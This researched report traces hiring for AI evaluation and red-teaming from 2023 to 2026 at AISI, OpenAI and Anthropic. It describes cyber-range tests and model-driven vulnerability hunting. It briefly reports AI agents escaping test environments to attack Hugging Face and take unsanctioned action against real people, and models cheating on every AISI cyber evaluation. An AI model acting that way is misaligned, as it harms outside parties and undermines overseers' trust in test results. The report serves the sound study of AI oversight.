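# The growth of hiring for AI evaluation and red-teaming, 2023 to 2026

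## What evaluators and red-teamers do, and who employed them in early 2023

AI evaluators test AI models to learn what they can do, what they tend to do, and what a determined user can make them do. Red-teamers attack a model or its safeguards to find failures before others do. In early 2023 few people did either as a full-time job. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, the best-known of that period, relied heavily on academics and other professionals who each contributed about a week's work at most. By late 2026 AI companies, government institutes and independent organisations were all advertising for evaluators and red-teamers.

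### Evaluation, red-teaming and dangerous capabilities

Evaluation is a wider term than red-teaming. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) uses it for any "empirical assessment of a model's properties". Researchers already tested models for racial and gender bias, toxicity, truthfulness and recitation of copyrighted text. Shevlane and colleagues wanted to add tests for far larger harms, on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which very few existing tests addressed. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model has an ability that could contribute to such harm. They list nine such abilities, including hacking, deception, help with acquiring weapons, and "self-proliferation", in which a model breaks out of its local environment and keeps itself running elsewhere. In their scheme, separate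 alignment evaluations test whether a model would put its abilities to harmful use.

A dangerous-capability evaluation also differs from a benchmark, the standard set of questions or problems that AI researchers use to compare models. Beth Barnes, who co-founded the testing organisation METR, explained the difference in a 2024 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. She said a benchmark is usually just a data set and may have no specific purpose. Her team starts by describing how something very bad might happen and works backwards to a measurement, with a protocol for running it properly and a judgement of how much the result proves.

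Red-teamers have more freedom. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, and who can adapt their attacks to the particular system. Researchers have questioned whether red-teaming gives reproducible results, since the outcome depends on who is on the team, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model has. What a test finds therefore depends partly on whom the employer hires. If a red team finds nothing, that does not show the risk is low, especially if the team had little access or money.

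*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful text appears. They don't show whether anyone could act on that text, or could have got just as far with a search engine. Testing this requires a comparison with people who lack the model, which is closer to running an experiment than to attacking a system. In practice, evaluators combine the methods. When Anthropic assessed in 2026 whether its model Claude Mythos Preview could help with biological weapons, it used automated tests, expert red-teaming and a trial with biology PhD graduates.

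### One hacking evaluation, from threat to release decision

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. In April 2026 it published the results of its hacking tests on Mythos Preview, which are a useful example because AISI has also published much about its methods.

The work begins with a description of the threat, here an attacker who already has a way into a company's network and directs a model to steal data from a protected internal database. Writing this description requires knowing how real intrusions unfold and which parts a model could plausibly take over. That calls for security specialists and, in a government, people who follow what criminals and hostile states are doing.

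Next, specialists turn the threat into tasks that a computer can run repeatedly. AISI's smaller tasks include capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Its larger tasks are cyber ranges, or simulated networks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a range called "The Last Ones", where the attack has 32 steps across nine milestones, including reconnaissance, credential theft, movement between machines, and reverse engineering. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

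Few people can write a task like that. AISI describes its ranges as "expert-built". Barnes told Filan that tasks are easiest to write when ordinary contractors can build and check them, and much harder when they require top machine-learning engineers, who are in short supply, or involve hacking that nobody on the team understands. Mundane mistakes are also common. For example, a task that a researcher could finish on a laptop may be impossible from a data centre because a website blocks the model as a bot.

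A poor score means little if the testers got less out of the model than an attacker would. Getting the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation, is a job for machine-learning engineers. In AISI's original set-up for The Last Ones, the model ran inside a program that let it issue commands, act on the results and use the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that performance was still rising at that limit.

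Elicitation can also conflict with other aims. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI's evaluators capped their smaller tasks at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and accepted that the cap would understate what the models can do.

Other engineers have to contain the model while it attacks its targets. Later in 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. On 1 October, the institute described changes to the security of its tests.

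Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Ten attempts is a small sample, so scoring needs people who know statistics. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted that this gap was within the margin of error.

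Scoring a model also requires human experts to take the same test. AISI timed people on just over a third of its smaller tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, and it has only a few human completion times for the six longest tasks. Someone must also check how the model reached its answer, because it may have cheated. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations.

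Reporting these results takes writers who understand the test and can write for officials and companies. AISI noted that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but not how it would do against good defences. Such findings also go out of date quickly. By May AISI had done a second round of testing, on a newer version of the same model, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed "Cooling Tower", a second range on which the earlier version had failed.

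Someone other than the evaluators usually decides whether to release a model. At Anthropic, subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the documents go to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. This officer judges what the findings mean under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which test results require which safeguards.

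The framework did not settle how to release Mythos Preview, though. After finding in its own testing that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, Anthropic released it only to a small number of partners for defensive work. The company said its policy had not required this restriction. It also acknowledged that the model had reached the top of the scale on many of its most objective tests. It therefore relied on trends and its staff's impressions, so the last step needs managers who can weigh less objective evidence.

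### Who did this work in early 2023

Three kinds of employer now hire for these steps. AI companies test their own models, which Shevlane and colleagues considered irreplaceable because a company's own researchers know the design and have the deepest access. They suggested that companies set up a testing group that is independent of the teams building the models and reports directly to the organisation's leaders. Government safety institutes, such as AISI, also test frontier models. Outside evaluators are non-government organisations that test models built by others. One of them, METR, is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations. It accepts no funding from AI companies but does use free access to their models.

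Most of this did not exist in early 2023. AISI first evaluated frontier systems in November of that year, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In May, Shevlane and colleagues called the supply of outside auditors "under-developed" and could list only a few early projects on extreme risks. In one, Google DeepMind researchers tested manipulation through a game in which the model had to get an unwitting person to say a particular word.

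Microsoft already had an AI red team, formed in 2018, which it describes as one of the first in the industry to cover both security and "responsible AI", the company's term for wider concerns about harm from AI. Red-teaming as a profession came from computer security, where it means testing an organisation's defences by acting as the attacker. OpenAI admitted in 2023 that it was using the term more loosely and said it was looking for clearer words.

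OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023, is the fullest record from that time of how a company tested a frontier model. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, and engaged more than 50 of them. They came mainly from research and industry, and their backgrounds included chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, law, education and healthcare. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR, had early access as part of the same effort. OpenAI's own staff also built automated tests to measure how often the model produced hate speech or advice on self-harm and crime.

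The experts who worked on weapons researched the same questions with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines, and they finished sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* reports that red-team reports still rarely include this kind of comparison. The outside security experts OpenAI contracted found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building working attacks. A specialist could find this out without a simulated corporate network. Three years later, models could carry out a whole attack, so evaluators needed such networks and people to build and guard them.

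Testing the model was short, part-time work rather than a regular job. For *OpenAI's red team*, published in the Financial Times, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers, including a chemical engineering professor, a community-college English instructor, doctoral students, and a lawyer in Nairobi who was the only tester from Africa. Each expert spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those interviewed were paid about $100 an hour. For 50 people, that is 500 to 2,000 hours in total. The upper figure is about a year's work for one full-time employee, and at the reported rate the testing would have cost OpenAI at most about $200,000 in fees.

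OpenAI acknowledged that its selection of testers had gaps. The testers typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and choosing them for their research or industry experience probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

### Why the headcounts are hard to compare

The figure of "more than 50 experts" can mislead because it is larger than the staff of many organisations that test AI models, but counts only temporary advisers, not employees. Murgia gives the figure as 50 and writes that OpenAI "hired" them, which readers could mistake for 50 new posts.

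Official figures can also be misleading. In February 2024 AISI announced that it had hired 23 researchers since October, and in May it said its technical team had more than 30 people. The difference between these numbers doesn't show how much the team grew, because the first counts new hires over a few months and the second counts the whole technical team at one time. Technical staff means researchers and engineers, so neither figure includes people in policy, operations or administration.

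Headcounts from team pages depend on which groups are included, although they look more exact. On 24 November 2026, METR's page listed 25 technical staff and 7 operations staff, with separate headings for leadership, policy staff, advisors, research collaborators and specialist partners. Counting only technical staff gives 25, adding operations staff gives 32, and including the other groups gives many more. A team page also shows only who is there on the day, and it can lag behind arrivals and departures.

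Job adverts show the hires an employer wants to make, which may differ from those it makes. One advert can cover several posts or stay open for months without a hire, and some posts go to people who never saw an advert. Press estimates often rely on the memory of current or former staff, but they may be the only evidence when a company publishes nothing. In large companies, an engineer may spend half the week on dangerous-capability tests and the other half on the product, and sources may differ on whether to count that person as an evaluator.

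For these reasons, every count below is given with its date, its source and the groups it includes. A note marks any count whose source does not make clear whether it covers contractors or non-technical staff. A difference between two counts is described as growth or decline only when both cover the same kind of people.

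## OpenAI: the Preparedness team from 2023 to its disputed break-up in 2026

Seven months after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI announced a permanent team, called Preparedness, to do much of the testing it had previously given to temporary experts. It put Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, in charge. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which OpenAI denied. The newspaper and the company agree on most of what changed, but differ over whether specialists in separate risks who report to the same boss still count as a team.

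### The framework and the posts it created

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in *Frontier risk and preparedness*, shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, dates the company's accompanying statement to 26 October 2023. OpenAI had joined other AI companies in making voluntary safety commitments that July, and the summit was an occasion to show progress on them.

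OpenAI gave the team four areas to evaluate and red-team: persuasion aimed at individuals; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning a model's ability to copy itself and cope with new conditions without human help. The team also had to write and maintain a policy linking test results to protective measures. OpenAI first called the policy the Risk-Informed Development Policy and soon renamed it the Preparedness Framework.

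In his December talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) placed the team between two existing ones. Safety Systems dealt with people who abused OpenAI's products, and Superalignment dealt with AI systems that might themselves harm people. Preparedness covered the remaining risks, which Madry described as bad people doing bad things with AI. The distinction between Preparedness and Safety Systems was slight from the start, and OpenAI later made Preparedness part of Safety Systems.

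Madry also described the framework, which he was then finishing. Preparedness would grade each risk, track it and forecast how it would develop. The framework would set "safety baselines" for when to tighten security, halt a release or stop developing a model. The team would report every month to the company's leaders and to a new Safety Advisory Group, whose members would come from research, product and the safety teams. Madry also wanted safety drills, audits, a fast track for urgent findings and a continuing search for risks that nobody had listed.

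OpenAI now needed employees for these duties because a consultant who spends 40 hours on one model can find a serious flaw, but can't report every month or test the next model in the same way. Madry's standard of proof added to the work. He told his staff that they had to be able to say whether a risk was real yet, and that they needed especially good grounds for answering no. He had also found little science in the field to draw on.

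The most general of OpenAI's later job adverts was *Researcher, Preparedness*, for work on identifying and tracking catastrophic risks. *Data Scientist, Preparedness* was for an analyst on the same team. Other posts in Safety Systems covered a single risk. In September 2025 the company advertised for a *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk*, a senior scientist to run its defences against biological and chemical misuse. It also sought a counterpart for cybersecurity. For the post of *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, OpenAI favoured candidates who had managed a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.

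Many of these jobs mix testing with other work. OpenAI wanted its *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* to build evaluations, design red-teaming and develop new safeguards. This overlap makes it hard to count the team's evaluators, even with a full staff list.

OpenAI also recruited through a competition. It offered up to ten entrants $25,000 each in credits for using its models if they identified plausible catastrophic misuses that others might have missed. It planned to look for job candidates among the best entrants. It received hundreds of entries, and about 70% of entrants stressed persuasion. The winning ideas included tampering with patients' medication doses and causing plane crashes by radio. OpenAI published the results without saying whether it had hired any of the winners.

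The company also gave no headcount when it announced the team. In *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an OpenAI employee named two early members, Tejal and Kevin. Madry mentioned Kevin and a third colleague, Todor, in his talk. With Madry, that makes at least four people by December 2023, but neither the post nor the talk gave a full list. Two years later, in an advert for a new head, OpenAI described the team as "small, high-impact". These sources give no total for any date, so they cannot show how much the team grew.

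### Three heads and a long vacancy

Madry led the team for about nine months. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing it, according to the newsletter Obsolete, which drew on reporting by The Information. A few days later, US senators wrote to chief executive Sam Altman about safety at the company. An unnamed former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had been the last person in a safety job there with any real power, but Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, writes that safety remained a related part of his new role.

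Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, while Tejal Patwardhan, presumably the Tejal in the hiring post, ran the team day to day. In April 2025 Candela disclosed on LinkedIn that he had left the role three weeks earlier to become an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI. He wanted to write code again after 11 years. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that he later moved to lead recruiting, which left the company without a dedicated permanent head of preparedness.

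When Obsolete asked about Candela's move, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had recently reorganised its safety work. The Safety Advisory Group, under Sandhini Agarwal, had taken over all governance, including decisions about which safeguards a test result required. The spokesperson also said that several teams now shared the preparedness work. This was 15 months before the reported break-up.

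OpenAI published a second version of the framework shortly after Obsolete's enquiry. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was broadly pleased with the update but noticed that it had dropped OpenAI's earlier promise to test versions of its models trained further to excel in risky fields such as bioengineering. Such tests require subject experts and extra training runs, so without the promise the company could meet its own rules with less evaluation work. The Financial Times had reported a week earlier that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The spokesperson called that kind of description unfair and said the company's practices remained rigorous.

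Preparedness had by then outlasted two other safety teams. OpenAI disbanded Superalignment in May 2024, when its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. It broke up AGI Readiness in October, when senior adviser Miles Brundage resigned, and other departments absorbed his team. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Neither team mainly did testing, but Superalignment's closure mattered for Preparedness. Madry had assigned the danger of AI systems acting against people's wishes to Superalignment, and Preparedness's later job adverts cover it.

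OpenAI started looking for a permanent head of the team in December 2025. A job board dates OpenAI's listing, *Head of Preparedness* (2025), to 18 December, and Altman publicised it nine days later. The job paid $555,000 a year plus equity. Altman warned applicants that it would be stressful and that they would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately". Rogelberg reported that Altman described models as improving quickly and beginning to present "some real challenges". Earlier that month, OpenAI had warned that some of its upcoming models could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk.

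According to a fuller copy of the advert, OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness*, the new head would be directly responsible for capability evaluations, threat models (descriptions of how someone could cause harm with a model) and safeguards, and would make sure that test results affected release decisions. Despite the $555,000 salary, OpenAI expected this person to lead only a small core team and to get much of the work done through colleagues elsewhere in Safety Systems.

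Dylan Scandinaro took the job in February 2026, about ten months after Candela left. He came from Anthropic, where he had also worked on AI safety. Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and planned to work with him on changes across the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro wrote that there was a lot to do and not much time.

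### The summer of 2026

Scandinaro had been in post for about five months when the management above him changed. Wired broke the news on 10 July. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), which relayed Wired's report, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new position of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024 and whose work included the preparedness evaluations, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head.

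The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, weeks after models under test had escaped and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face (relayed in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). OpenAI had made senior staff in existing teams responsible for each subject, with different people covering biological risk and cybersecurity. Scandinaro stayed to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. OpenAI called the change streamlining. It was preparing to go public, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests".

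OpenAI disputed the account on 18 August, when a spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The Next Web added the denial to the top of its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

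The spokesperson's denial does not contradict the reported division of work by subject, as The Next Web pointed out. The spokesperson's list does not include persuasion, one of the four original areas, or anyone with the job of head of preparedness. The division was not entirely new, though. OpenAI had advertised for a biological and chemical lead ten months before the reported break-up, while the head's post was empty.

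### Whether anyone still has the whole picture

The Next Web argues that the important loss is that no single team now sees all the risks together. This is a practical concern because dangers can combine. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, involved both hacking skill and models acting without permission, which are different specialists' subjects. A cybersecurity lead and a self-improvement lead could each judge their own part tolerable and miss what the two abilities make possible together. The article also raises the issue of accountability, since under the old structure regulators, reporters and OpenAI's staff knew which team had made the judgement when a model reached a critical level of risk.

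That probably overstates what Preparedness controlled. According to OpenAI, by April 2025 the Safety Advisory Group under Agarwal was deciding which safeguards a test result required. The testing team supplied evidence for those decisions. That team had no permanent head for most of the following year, and OpenAI already described its work as spread over several teams. If the company lacked an overall view of its risks in August 2026, part of the problem began before July.

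OpenAI has also tried to hire someone to provide such a view. The person hired through its undated advert, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, would "own" a holistic approach to frontier risks, keep threat models for every area of misuse and for loss of control, and work with the biology and cybersecurity leads. The company describes this person as a "central node" between technical, governance and policy staff. But the advert does not show that anyone has the job, and a threat modeller who explains priorities to colleagues has less authority than a head who is responsible for the evaluations.

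OpenAI most likely lost a senior manager who worked only on preparedness. It had advertised the head of preparedness post, at $555,000, as running the whole programme from threat model to safeguard. In the spokesperson's account, the only person above all three specialist leads is Jain, who also runs the rest of Safety Systems. She may manage preparedness well, but she has less time for it than a dedicated head would.

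The Next Web also sets out a case for the new arrangement. A central risk team can turn into a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them, and its assessors may know less about a model than the people who built it. Many security organisations have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason. OpenAI's separate Agent Safety team works in roughly this way, and its evaluators can help to fix faults as well as report them. OpenAI's job advert *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* asks for people who will turn real failures of AI agents into repeatable tests and training data, working closely with the staff who train its models. It does not require earlier safety experience.

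It isn't clear, though, that the Preparedness specialists have moved next to the model builders. OpenAI says that their leads report to the head of safety, and it advertises their posts under Safety Systems. The July merger did bring them closer to the builders by putting safety and research under Glaese. This structure differs from the independent testing group that Shevlane and colleagues recommended in 2023. Its risk is that the executive who receives a warning is also responsible for the research that the warning would delay. OpenAI could have had the benefits of close collaboration without that risk, because evaluators can work beside engineers every day and still report to someone else.

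Both sides could cite events in August. Early that month, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, after finding that it might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. The company discussed that finding again on the day of its denial, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. After more evaluations, OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Astra was the first model it had rated Critical, a level that requires stronger safeguards.

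Evaluators at OpenAI could therefore still test a model against the framework, and a bad result still had consequences. This is evidence that the reorganisation had not disabled the function. It is weaker evidence that the new structure works well, because OpenAI has not disclosed who decided to slow down, and the staff had developed their tests and habits under the old structure. Evaluators will also face more pressure when a finding threatens a major release and no public incident has just embarrassed the company.

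### Posts and hiring after the reorganisation

The coverage of Preparedness contains no evidence of job cuts, and The Next Web wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI had made a similar change early in 2026, when it disbanded its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved all seven employees to other teams. Exact figures for OpenAI teams are rare, but this one doesn't indicate the size of Preparedness, because mission alignment did not test models.

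Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes a "spate of departures" from the safety and alignment teams, including those of Heidecke and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. Joshua Achiam, who had led mission alignment, also left.

Meanwhile, the legal reasons for employing evaluators had grown. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it would meet new rules in California and the European Union, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The company could still reorganize the staff who ran the tests, but it had now tied the tests to legal requirements as well as its own promises.

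OpenAI was still advertising for the work in the autumn. A copy of its job advertisement *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, saved on 15 October, contains the words "Preparedness is hiring". The post, in San Francisco or London, covers risk assessment before release, automated searches for misbehaviour and red-teaming of the methods used to monitor models. OpenAI wants someone who can manage others if necessary, because it "might need to rapidly scale" the work. Recursive self-improvement is also Scandinaro's new subject, so his move may have given him a narrower job in a growing area.

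A second advert, OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, still named the Preparedness team in a copy saved on 20 November. This is weak evidence for OpenAI's claim that the team still exists, because companies reuse standard descriptions and OpenAI may not have updated this one after July. The salary is more informative because OpenAI did change it. In February, OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) offered $295,000 to $445,000 for a post with the same title, while the November copy offers $380,000 to $500,000. The $85,000 increase at the bottom of the range suggests that OpenAI did not want fewer of these researchers, though it does not show how many it hired.

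In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety. Resources may mean computing power as much as people, so this is not a staffing figure. In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It hopes to develop these into safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. Such a rule would give evaluators work throughout training as well as before a release.

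OpenAI's fullest later account of its methods, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates from 18 November. It follows a model from research through internal use to public release. The first stage covers containment, the second covers alignment tests and close monitoring, and the third covers protection against misuse. A further part deals with incidents. None of its headings concerns teams or staffing. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside evaluators would examine its models and safeguards from the inside.

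## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: specialist testing teams inside the company

Anthropic's best-known testers have worked in one group, the Frontier Red Team, which Logan Graham has led from the start. The team had 11 people at the end of 2024 and about 15 from September 2025 to the spring of 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos Preview for hacking ability. Other Anthropic employees test models under different team names, so these figures don't include all of the company's evaluators. Google DeepMind's evaluators work inside a wider safety group, which makes them much harder to count.

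### From one adviser to fifteen researchers

Graham advised the British prime minister on AI and research funding until July 2022. He became head of the Frontier Red Team in November 2022, according to a CV filed with the US Congress in December 2025 (Graham, 2025). Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, which the company wrote after July 2023, mentions a former UK government official, presumably Graham, who "is launching a new research team" for this kind of testing. The most likely explanation for the two dates is that he began the work almost alone and started hiring in the second half of 2023.

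Anthropic gained a political reason to hire in July 2023, when it joined the same White House commitments as OpenAI, which included internal and external security testing. Days later, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) described the company's early work on national-security risks. Anthropic's earlier published red-teaming had used crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online and can't usually judge whether a model's advice on pathogens is any good.

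Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had 11 people by December 2024, according to Sam Schechner of the Wall Street Journal. Two months later it was recruiting in both the US and Britain. In *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, team member Heaton (2025) linked to seven job adverts. Two were for engineers to build and run evaluations, and five were for small sub-teams researching autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The sub-teams started by asking what it would mean for a model to be dangerous in their field, and ended by giving safe demonstrations to officials and other outsiders.

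Anthropic's red team had about 15 researchers in September 2025, including a bioengineering expert and three physicists, according to *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025). Graham told Goldman that the team wanted "craftiness" more than any other skill or particular background.

After that, the reported number did not change. Graham gave it as 15 researchers in his December CV, and Futurism's article *Myth or Legend?*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, gave it as 15 employees around the time of Mythos Preview's announcement in April 2026. All four counts appear to cover only employees, so the growth from 11 to about 15 is probably real. It is less certain that the team then stayed the same size. Graham wrote that he "built and directed" a team of 15, which could include people who had left, and journalists sometimes repeat old figures. Some members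 could also have left and been replaced without changing the total. Anthropic lost safety staff in this period, including Dylan Scandinaro, who went to OpenAI to run Preparedness, though he may not have belonged to this team.

Graham's CV also mentions "dozens of external contractors". If that is right, the team has had more contractors than permanent staff. Like OpenAI in 2022, Anthropic hires outside specialists for individual projects, but its permanent staff can apply the specialists' knowledge to the next model.

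### How the safety framework creates posts

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the clearest reason for Anthropic's permanent posts. Until February 2026, Anthropic used it to sort models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter security and safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic had to test a model before assigning it a level, so every important release needed a set of evaluations. In 2024 the company advertised for a *Research Engineer, RSP Evaluations (Autonomy)* to build tests that would help decide a model's level. In a later advert, which survives on a job board, Anthropic said it was "building a team" to develop and run these evaluations.

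By mid-2025 Anthropic had a Frontier Red Team. The job advertisement *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)* offered $280,000 to $425,000 for engineers who could write reliable software and think like attackers. Applicants did not need experience in AI research or expertise in any of the risks, because they would build tools for biologists and security specialists to make their own tests. Earlier projects included running thousands of evaluations at once and cutting analysis time from days to minutes.

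Automation of this kind weakens the link between the number of models and the number of jobs. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) draws on a year of work across four model releases, when the team had about 11 people. A fifth release would not have required a quarter more staff. The framework created a need for a standing team but did not set its size.

Goldman reported that the Frontier Red Team's assessments led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, making it the company's first model at that level. Anthropic called the step precautionary. It tightened security around the model and blocked answers that might help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon.

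In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the framework with a third version, which no longer requires it to assign each model a level. Instead the company publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models. If it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must also explain how the new model changes the assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview was the first under these rules, and it shows that the set of tests can change from model to model. Anthropic had dropped biological tests that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had already mastered. It still ran its automated research tasks, but Mythos Preview beat the top human thresholds on all of them, so the tasks could no longer show that a model was too weak to speed up AI research dramatically.

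Anthropic needs more people when automated tests stop being informative. More than a dozen experts tested how much Mythos Preview could help with biological weapons, and two more tested it on chemical weapons. Anthropic also ran two trials with PhD-level biologists. In one, 12 participants used the model to write a procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. In the other, 10 participants used it to plan a biological catastrophe. Each participant had up to 16 hours, for a total of up to 352 hours, or almost nine working weeks. That total excludes the control group, the staff who designed the trials and the outside experts who graded the second one.

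Procedures written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average out of a possible 18, compared with 6.6 for those written with Claude Opus 4.6, but nobody produced a complete one. These mixed results were useful because they showed a gap between knowing a lot of biology and writing a plan that works, which a multiple-choice test would not have revealed. But the trial was small, and earlier groups had worked under somewhat different conditions.

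Anthropic now also needs some evaluation results before its own staff can use a model. For the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing wide internal use of an early version of Mythos Preview, on 24 February. The system card followed six weeks later. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had sections on unreleased models and on the review that precedes internal use. Evaluators who once worked towards a launch date now have work to do even if a model is never released.

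### The people who tested Mythos Preview for hacking

The Frontier Red Team's best-documented work in 2026 was less closely tied to the framework. Anthropic reported the team's hacking tests separately from its RSP evaluations, under the heading "Frontier Red Team results". The tests consisted of two benchmarks and an experiment in which researchers asked models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

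Mythos Preview had come close to the top of the existing benchmarks, so Anthropic's researchers started looking for previously unknown flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that a model can't have memorised the answer to such a test. They write that "a small team of researchers on our staff" spent several weeks on the search.

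The method needed little human work per attempt. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked Mythos Preview to find a security flaw. The model first ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain one. Many copies of the model then worked on different files, starting with the most likely. Each copy could read the code and run the program to check suspected flaws. Another copy reviewed the reports and discarded trivial ones. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings.

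Checking the results was slower. Anthropic contracted security professionals to examine each serious report by hand before sending it to the software's maintainers. At the time of writing, Carlini and colleagues had found thousands of apparently serious flaws. The contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. The researchers warned that they might eventually have to relax the human review.

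Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning. With flaws this easy to find, hacking evaluations needed people who could tell whether a flaw was serious and report it responsibly, and those people were scarce. Anthropic hired contractors for much of that work, and a count of the team would not include them.

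The report lists 26 authors in two groups, the first of 7 and the second of 19, with Graham in the second. If the Frontier Red Team really had 15 members, at least 11 of the 26 worked outside it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a follow-up in May by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), has five authors, all from the first group. A reasonable guess is that five to seven people did the core of the hacking research and many others helped for part of the time, but author lists don't record hours, may credit managers and editors as well as testers, and can leave out contractors.

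### A new place in the company

Until 2026 the team belonged to Anthropic's policy division under Jack Clark, a co-founder, while the company's other safety teams reported to its technical leaders. Clark told Goldman that this was a "very intentional decision", because the team was meant to inform public debate as well as the company's own choices. Some months earlier, Heaton had described the team as embedded in both the policy and research organisations, which may be how it felt to the people doing the work.

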